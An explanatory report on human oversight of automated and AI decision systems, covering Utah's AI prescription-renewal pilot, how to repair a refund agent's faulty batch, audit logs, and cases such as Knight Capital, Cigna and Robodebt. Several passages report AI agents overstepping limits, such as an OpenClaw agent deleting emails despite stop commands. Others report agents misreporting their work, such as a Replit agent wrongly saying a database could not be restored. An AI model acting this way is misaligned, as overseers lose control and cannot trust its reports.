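In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed something similar. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and giving several other drugs their own rules. Before renewing any of the three anti-clotting drugs, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year afterwards.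 The AI would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids by itself.

The state has since reported removing one drug and clarifying the process for certain others. Fierce Healthcare later put the number of drugs at 191. These changes did not alter the number of patients in each phase.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20 urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient might stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though the agreement promised to share results with the state medical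 board.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were reviewing every renewal before release, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before each new phase, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also invited the Board to examine the results as they came in.

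That answers the demand for an immediate suspension reasonably well, provided the physicians review carefully. It answers the Board's main concern less well, which becomes most pressing in phases 2 and 3. The promise to stop if safety benchmarks are missed also means little unless the benchmarks are given as numbers. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the later phases, opposing any plan for an AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

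The state made a better argument in the May memorandum, which compared the AI with how renewals usually happen. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives each one little attention. Pharmacists in most states can supply a limited refill from dispensing records alone. Patients who can't get a renewal may also go without their medicine, which can be dangerous. If ordinary renewals are this cursory, a careful AI could be an improvement even if it makes some mistakes.

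But the memorandum conceded that these comparisons are incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. A patient's full medical history also matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. The office decided against requiring access to that history, because patients without a regular doctor might lose the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined.

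### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic has moved more slowly than many people expected. In March, the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous system. In July, the company still expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to Perrone's Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. By then the state had set up a joint working group with the Board and started an independent review of Doctronic's results.

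In October the state approved three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

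A first prescription is a new kind of case because the AI has to diagnose the patient and choose a drug, whereas for a renewal a clinician has already done both. Good results on renewals are therefore little evidence of how well an AI will prescribe for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has its own three stages of physician review, so the state isn't relying on Doctronic's record.

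Utah may also limit how far any of these companies can move from review to monitoring. On November 24, the AI office published draft legislation for 2027, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output before it reaches the patient and has the authority to reject it. This rules out checking only a sample, checking outputs afterwards, and review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge them.

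By that definition, only phase 1 of Doctronic's pilot includes meaningful review, and only if its physicians aren't overloaded. Systems that act without such review could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. So even a company that passed every test would have no permanent right to move from review to monitoring unless the legislature changed the draft or later enacted another law.

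## Stopping and repairing a bad batch

Imagine that the refund agent has passed its tests and now runs under monitoring and audit. After ten days, the retailer discovers that the agent has been counting the 30-day deadline from the order date. It has made 100,000 decisions in that time and wrongly refused about 2,000 customers. The retailer should take these steps, in this order:

1. Halt the agent, or at least the part of its work that the fault affects. List any outputs it left half finished, such as a refund without an email.
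2. Keep the records. Suspend automatic deletion, and copy the instructions, settings and logs before anybody changes them.
3. Find the shared fault and the date it began.
4. List every output the fault touched.
5. Undo the harm, or compensate people where that is impossible.
6. Tell those affected.
7. Audit the corrected agent before restarting it.

If staff keep a copy of the old version when they rewrite the faulty clause, they can test whether the old wording caused the refusals. In a test environment, they can give the agent some of the same requests several times each, changing only that clause. If the agent refuses the requests under the old wording and pays them under the new one, staff have probably found the cause.

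### How many customers, and which ones

An audit of 300 random decisions would find about six of the wrong refusals. From those, the retailer could estimate 2,000 in the whole batch, although the true number could be from about 700 to 4,300. That estimate is precise enough to justify stopping the agent, but the retailer would know only about six of the people it owes money. An audit ten times as large would cost $22,500 and still identify only about 60 of them.

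To find the rest, the retailer has to search its logs. It needs the refused requests that customers made more than 30 days after ordering but within 30 days of delivery. If the log contains those dates, the search takes seconds, and clerks then confirm the results at the usual two minutes and $1.50 each. With fewer fields, they have to recheck many more cases:

| What the log holds for each request | Cases to recheck | Hours | Cost |
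|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, reason and all three dates | 2,000 | 67 | $3,000 |
| Decision and reason | 3,500 | 117 | $5,250 |
| Decision only | 22,000 | 733 | $33,000 |
| Only that the agent handled the request | 100,000 | 3,333 | $150,000 |

The second row covers every refusal for lateness, and the third every refusal of any kind. Mistakes are also rarer in the larger groups, which makes them harder to spot. Wrong refusals are 57% of the cases in the second row but 2% in the last. If clerks caught 70% of the wrong refusals in the full recheck, the retailer would spend $150,000 and still leave 600 customers unpaid.

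*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes actions like those in the last row as covered but not recoverable. Its example is a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. Payment records could help the retailer here, since a request without a payment was probably refused. They would help less with a fault that also caused wrong payments.

Some faults can't be found by searching dates or amounts. If the agent misjudged which coats were worn, the evidence is in the photographs. The retailer can then run a corrected agent on the saved requests and have clerks check the cases where the two decisions differ. This misses any case that both versions get wrong, so the clerks should also check a random sample of the cases where the decisions match, much as lawyers sample the documents they discard.

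Such a sample can't prove that the list is complete. If clerks check 300 of the 20,000 refusals that aren't on the list of late-return mistakes and find no more mistakes, those 20,000 could still include up to about 200. The retailer should let any refused customer ask for a new decision. A search also saves little work when most of the batch is wrong. In Michigan, even a perfect search would have left 70% of the re-examined fraud findings to correct.

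### What the log has to contain

| Record | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| Instructions and policy version | Finds the decisions made under the faulty wording |
| Version of the model and the software around it | Shows whether the fault began with an upgrade |
| Inputs, such as dates, letters and photographs | Finds similar cases and lets someone decide them again |
| Each action, with its details, time and authority | Shows what the agent paid, to whom and under which permission |
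| Alarms and blocked actions | Helps date the fault |
| Human approvals, corrections and overrides | Shows which mistakes staff have already repaired |

Published designs for agent logs contain most of these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the action the model proposed, the verdict of each automatic check, the policy version, any human approval, and a digital fingerprint of the running code. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds human overrides and the scope of the agent's access.

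Minimum standards for logs can require too little detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record 2,000 emails without showing who received them. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

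Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and model providers may forbid customers to store it. At the refund desk, a line such as "ordered 34 days ago, so too late" would quickly reveal the fault. But the agent won't word every refusal the same way, and its reasoning may omit the deciding fact, so the retailer should search the order dates in its own system rather than the logged reasoning.

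The agent's summary of its work can't replace these records. An agent that has misread the deadline will report that it followed the policy by refusing late requests, both for the 2,000 customers it wrongly refused and for the 1,500 who really were late. It may also be wrong about what can be repaired, as the Replit agent was when it told its user he couldn't restore his database.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends comparing the log with an independent record in both directions. Every payment in the payment system should have a log entry, and every refund in the log should have a payment. A missing entry means the log is incomplete, and a missing payment may mean a customer is still waiting for money. Refusals involve no payment, so the retailer has to compare them with the mail server's record and the list of incoming requests.

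The agent should not be able to edit or delete any of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

Privacy is a reason to delete the letters and photographs sooner, since they may reveal a customer's illness or home. The retailer can restrict who sees them, but if it deletes them after seven days and a fault goes unnoticed for ten, it will have lost those from the first three days. It should keep them for at least as long as it might take to notice a fault and finish the repair.

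### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades while its staff tried to repair a trading program that was still running. The program was ordinary software, not an AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

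The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and hadn't tested the function again.

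At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight started emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Because the account also held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

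The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although going back to the previous version is often a sensible repair. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, on which Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

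The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS required far less knowledge than repairing it. Staff could see that the account was far over its limit well before they knew which server was at fault. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If it had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and the team could have spent the rest of the day finding the cause. A mistaken repair would then have delayed the fix without causing more trades.

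A company should rehearse the stop because staff under pressure may hesitate to turn customers away, and because the switch may not work. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, found this out with an OpenClaw agent connected to her email. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down on the computer that ran it. (An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the number deleted in the hundreds.)

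Yue had told the agent to ask for approval, but it lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space. A log should therefore contain the instructions the model received at each step. A copy of Yue's original instructions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Discord's wrongful bans

The chat platform Discord had to repair thousands of wrong decisions by its moderation system in July 2026. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the system had banned people for pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories. The system compares images with known harmful material, so it is closer to the automatic checks around an agent than to an agent itself.

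GMX quoted Discord as explaining that a match should only pause a user's uploads while a member of staff reviews the image. A bug turned the pause into a ban, which stayed in place after staff had cleared the account. Staff therefore reviewed every flagged image and caught these errors, but their decisions did not lift the bans.

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend in early July, when the company noticed it. That weekend was probably not unusual, because even if the bug began on May 1, it had already been causing an average of about 250 bans every two days. The company may have noticed because users had complained publicly in the preceding week. A daily search for accounts that staff had cleared but the system still banned could have exposed the problem in May.

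Discord said that it had unbanned everyone affected and should have caught the bug sooner, Windows Central reported. Both the count and the claim of a full repair come from the company. Lifting a ban doesn't make up for the time a user lost, which could be as much as two months, or undo the distress of a serious accusation. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended him over alleged child sexual abuse material when he had posted a Minecraft screenshot.

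### Repaying customers and restarting

The refund desk's mistakes are easier to fix. If the average refund is $50, the retailer has to pay the 2,000 customers $100,000, which it owed them anyway. Giving each customer a $10 credit for the delay would add $20,000.

The repayments are also a batch, so they can share a fault too. At the complaint rate assumed earlier for the desk, about 140 of the wrongly refused customers will have complained by the tenth day, and clerks may already have paid them. A program that ignored the clerks' payments would pay those customers twice. The retailer should repay 20 customers first and check the results in the payment system before paying the others.

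Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that some repairs need backups made beforehand. Other repairs depend on outsiders. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that an organisation has less control once its agents deal with other organisations' agents. If the refund agent has already arranged for a clearance company to take the refused goods, the retailer can stop its own agent but may have to negotiate to get the goods back.

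The message to each customer should admit the mistake, state the payment and explain how to dispute it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends showing affected people only the action that involved them, the claimed reason for it, who is responsible and what remedy they have. The retailer should also publish a notice, because the people its search missed won't get a message.

Before restarting the agent, the retailer has to test it on requests that fall between the two deadlines, which it used to get wrong. A random sample of 300 requests would include only about six of these. The retailer can rerun the 2,000 old cases, but it should also use new ones, in case the corrected wording works only on the old ones. About 200 new requests of this kind arrive each day, so in a day and a half clerks could check the agent's decisions on 299 of them before the decisions are released. If all were correct,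 the error rate for these requests would be below about 1%. The retailer can then use its usual test of 915 random decisions to check whether the new wording has caused errors elsewhere.

The retailer should also check whether the agent made the same mistake with other rules. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider what else could send erroneous orders. The SEC later criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". An agent that counts the refund deadline from the order date may make the same mistake with exchanges and warranties, and a search of refund refusals won't find the customers affected.

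## Deciding who answers for a bad batch

The retailer can find and repay the 2,000 customers it wrongly refused, but it also has to work out who should have prevented the mistake.

If clerks had approved every decision before release, each of the 42 clerks would have signed about 48 of the wrong refusals, and responsibility would seem to rest with them. Under monitoring, no clerk approved anything, and most of the people who could have prevented the refusals made their decisions weeks or months earlier. Someone wrote "30 days" without saying from when, someone chose the alarm thresholds, and a manager allowed the agent to move from review to monitoring. The person on duty could also have stopped the agent.

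Answering for a batch can mean paying for the harm, explaining it or facing discipline, and one person needn't do all three. The retailer has to pay its customers no matter who made the mistake. Air Canada tried to avoid paying a customer after its website chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

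It is harder to decide who answers inside the company.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

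One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and received much of the blame.

Clerks who review refunds could end up in the same position. Each reads 240 decisions a day with the agent's verdict on the screen, which encourages automation bias. When a bad batch is discovered, the manager who set that pace can blame the clerks who signed off on it. Monitoring doesn't remove this danger, because the manager could just as easily blame a single night-shift employee who had 50 alarms to watch.

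Operators sometimes have enough control to deserve part of the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so she deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case dealt only with her part in the accident.

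Personal accountability also appears to make people more careful. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance were less prone to automation bias. That supports naming a responsible person, provided that person has the means to be careful. A clerk needs the delivery date on the screen, time to look at it and permission to refuse without missing a daily target. If the retailer doesn't provide these, it can't reasonably treat the clerk's signature as a transfer of responsibility.

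### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, in which nobody deserves the blame. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns can behave in ways its makers didn't program and its operators couldn't foresee. Neither group then meets those conditions, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

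The refund agent seems to fit. Nobody at the retailer told it to count from the order date, and nobody could have found that mistake beforehand by inspecting the model's internal workings.

But we don't usually require as much foresight as the argument does. A retailer whose audits show a 1% error rate knows that the agent will get about 100 decisions wrong tomorrow, but not which ones. Someone decided to run the agent at that error rate and can answer for that decision. Unclear deadlines are also a well-known source of mistakes, so the retailer could have foreseen this kind of error without predicting the exact misreading.

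Philosophers still disagree about how much of the gap remains. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is none, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. That year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several gaps, including those in blame, in explaining decisions and in people's sense of duty to prevent harm. Their approach is more useful to a company, because each gap needs a different remedy. For example, a law can require a company to pay even if nobody was at fault, but customers will still lack an explanation if the company kept no logs.

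The more ordinary "problem of many hands" may matter more at the refund desk. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 as a situation in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The person who wrote the refund policy may have expected the test run to expose any unclear wording. The testers may have relied on the alarms, and the person who set the alarms may have relied on the audit. Each can say, with some justice, that somebody else should have caught the mistake.

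### Cigna's signatures

Cigna, a large US health insurer, has a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") that compares a patient's test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. The system is more than a decade old and isn't a modern AI agent. Citing internal documents and interviews with former staff, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that software picked out the mismatches and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

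Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the refund desk's two minutes per case, the same work would take 10,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. One of the company's former doctors said it took ten seconds to sign a batch of 50 denials.

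Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. A Cigna doctor signed the letter, which described the test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his medical records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

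Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. A company that measured its mistakes by counting successful appeals would miss most of them.

Cigna told the reporters that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody goes without care, because the reviews happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that Cigna would have to hire many more doctors to review each one.

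Muney's point resembles the argument for monitoring. It might be a good one if Cigna had tested the list, told patients that software applied it, and audited the denials. But patients who sued the company in July 2023 say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide.

Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the plans. The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language. The judge also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

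At this early stage of the case, the judge had to take most of the patients' allegations as true. The judge let some patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to them and broken a California law that lets only licensed health professionals make such denials. But the judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

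Three of the six patients couldn't pursue their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients had none on file. The patients suspected that Cigna hid its use of the system but had no evidence of this. People who challenge an automated decision often depend on records that only the company holds.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) disputes that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies breaking the law. Another patient left the case on August 12, 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Both sides then proposed that the patients ask by October 29 to represent everyone in their position, with the last written arguments on that request due in March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class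 action is under way in Connecticut, and no court has yet decided whether using PxDx broke the law.

So far, the signatures seem to have protected nobody. If the former employees are right, patients didn't get a doctor's judgement. A national news story named individual doctors and gave their denial counts. Cigna is still in court more than three years later and has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

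Telling the doctors to be more careful might not have helped. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, described finding the wrong name, body part or disease in patients' files in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). She said her bosses told her to work faster and threatened to fire her. Her complaint was about requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx, but it illustrates how a company can make a reviewer answer for accuracy while rewarding only speed.

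### Robodebt's missing check

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It used simple rules rather than AI, and it removed the human check. Officials had previously investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

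Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims benefits only in the second half, when she has no income. The averaged figures show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She then has to find payslips, perhaps several years old, to prove she owes nothing.

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, so an annual average couldn't show that someone owed a debt. The government conceded this in a court case in November 2019. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

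The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It repaid the roughly A$750 million it had collected and cancelled the rest. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and a second, reached in 2025, added A$475 million. SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) that the second settlement was approved in June and that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that about 125,000 people are due compensation, which a planned law would exempt from tax and benefit income tests.

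It took much longer to establish who was responsible. One department ran the scheme, another was in charge of the law and policy behind it, and nobody was clearly in charge of making sure the debts were real. Lawyers in the second department had advised in 2014 that averaging alone didn't comply with the law, yet the proposal that reached the cabinet said no change in the law was needed. The Royal Commission criticised ministers and senior officials and referred some people for further investigation. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

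Having an official sign each debt wouldn't have solved this. An official who saw only the averaged income would have had nothing to compare it with, and might have signed as quickly as Cigna's doctors. The old check was useful because officials collected new evidence.

### The law in December 2026

The main European and Californian rules don't generally require a person to review every output, although some narrower ones do:

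| Rule | When it applies | Must a person review every output? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products | No, with an exception for remote biometric identification |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 25, 2018 | No, if one of three exceptions applies and people can ask for a human decision |
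| EU Product Liability Directive | To products that go on the market after December 9, 2026 | No |
| California's AB 316 | Since January 1, 2026 | No |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1367.01(e) | Already in force | Yes, when a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

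These duties amount to monitoring. The exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, where a deployer generally can't act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The legislators evidently chose to require review of every output for only this use. Still, oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a regulator could decide that monitoring is too weak for some other use.

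Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed on the later dates in the table as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Companies have about a year left to prepare.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that decide who gets public benefits, but not an ordinary refund desk. Neither historical case is clearly covered. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which may describe Robodebt's averaging. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims handling.

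#### GDPR Article 22

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

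A company can therefore comply either by having a person genuinely review each decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or by relying on an exception and making a person available on request. The second option is compatible with monitoring.

Signing in bulk probably satisfies neither. European data-protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

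The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Credit-scoring companies therefore can't avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to the lender.

Refusing a European customer a $50 refund is probably not significant enough to trigger Article 22, but closing their account for suspected fraud might be. The retailer should have a person decide on account closures, or at least let the customer ask for a review by someone who can reverse them.

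#### Paying for harm

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a defective prescription agent could therefore claim under it, but a customer who didn't get a refund couldn't. The developer is mainly responsible, though a deployer may also count as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it.

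If a deployer's staff also missed an alarm, the developer can't use that to reduce what it owes the victim, but it may try to recover part of the money from the deployer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Good logs therefore help the developer's defence as well as the victim's case.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. A company therefore can't use the responsibility gap as an excuse in court. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the fault with others, so it isn't automatically liable. A retailer that can show a sensible specification, working alarms and honest audits is in a much better position to make those arguments.

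### Utah's contractual answer

A contract can settle some of these questions in advance. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions under physician review that decreases over three stages, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the system. Doctronic also agreed to hold the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division harmless, so they won't bear the cost if somebody sues them over the company's work.

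The licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules during the pilot, but anyone the AI harms can still seek any remedy the law allows. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same arrangement in the state's agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions.

The Doctronic agreement also addresses a crumple zone, since a physician's name may appear on renewals the physician played no part in. The division agreed not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician didn't deal directly with the patient or another health-care provider. Under this clause, unlike in Cigna's argument in court, a name on a document doesn't count as a medical decision. But the clause covers only action by the licensing division, so a patient could still sue the physician.

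Doctronic says its malpractice insurance explicitly covers the AI (Salivio, 2026, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*). Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, said of problems patients might have, "Whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk." That is a clearer commitment than most companies make, but an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and a statement in an interview isn't a contract with patients.

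Patients may also have trouble proving their case. The agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and give patients access to them. If the AI never asked about a dangerous symptom, the best evidence may be in Doctronic's own logs. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of to the state, but a right to a copy of the full exchange would protect patients better.

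Utah can't settle questions of federal law. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises two that Parikh, Gerke and Cohen raised in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system might need US Food and Drug Administration review as a medical device, and renewals without a licensed practitioner might break federal rules on misbranded drugs. The agreement leaves Doctronic subject to all federal law, so the company carries that risk as well.

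### Naming people at the refund desk

Before launching the agent, the retailer should decide who answers for each part of the system. Each person needs the power to prevent the failures they answer for, and should sign a dated record of what they decided and why. If the retailer waits until something goes wrong, people will have a reason to remember their roles differently.

The manager who approved the policy answers for the unclear wording behind the misread deadline. But the fault lasted ten days, when an alarm on late-return refusals could have revealed it within hours. If the retailer had no such alarm, the person who designed the monitoring answers for the delay. If the alarm went off and nobody acted, it should be possible to tell from that shift's log whether the person on duty ignored it or was dealing with a dozen other alarms.

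Responsibility for a model defect is harder to assign. The retailer may suspect that an upgrade changed the agent's behaviour, but the developer can reply that the instructions were unclear. The retailer can test this by running the same requests, with the same instructions, on the old and new versions. It should therefore ask for a contract that gives it continued access to the old version, requires notice of upgrades, and makes the developer pay a share of the repair costs if the model is at fault. Even if the model is at fault, the retailer is responsible for its decision to release the new version if it did so without repeating its tests.

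Responsibility is also harder to trace when a failure involves another organisation's agents. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation's own controls may not reach agents run by others. If a delivery company's agent reports the wrong delivery date, the retailer's refund agent may refuse a customer without making a mistake itself. The retailer still owes the refund, but it can try to recover the cost from the delivery company if its log shows the date it received and who sent it.

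In every row of this table, the retailer deals with the customer and pays for the repair first:

| Failure | Who answers for it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad specification: the agent followed the policy, but the result was wrong | The manager who approved the policy | The signed policy version, the answers from the test run and the clause behind each decision |
| Missed alarm: it went off and nobody acted | The person on duty, if they had the time and authority to stop the agent; otherwise the manager who arranged the shift | The times of the alarm and the response, the staff rota and the other alarms open at that moment |
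| Missed alarm: it never went off | The person who chose what to measure and set the threshold | The history of thresholds, the reasons for them and the totals on the day |
| Model defect: the agent broke a clear rule | The developer, as far as the contract and the law allow; also the retailer's technical manager, if the retailer skipped its tests | The results of the same requests on both versions, the date of the upgrade and the retailer's test results |
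| Ignored audit: the error rate was over the limit and the agent kept running | The executive who received the result and let the agent continue | The limit set in advance, the dated audit report, proof that the executive received it and the decision to continue |
| Early step down: people stopped reviewing before the agent had passed its tests | The manager who allowed the change | The pass mark, the test results and the signed approval |
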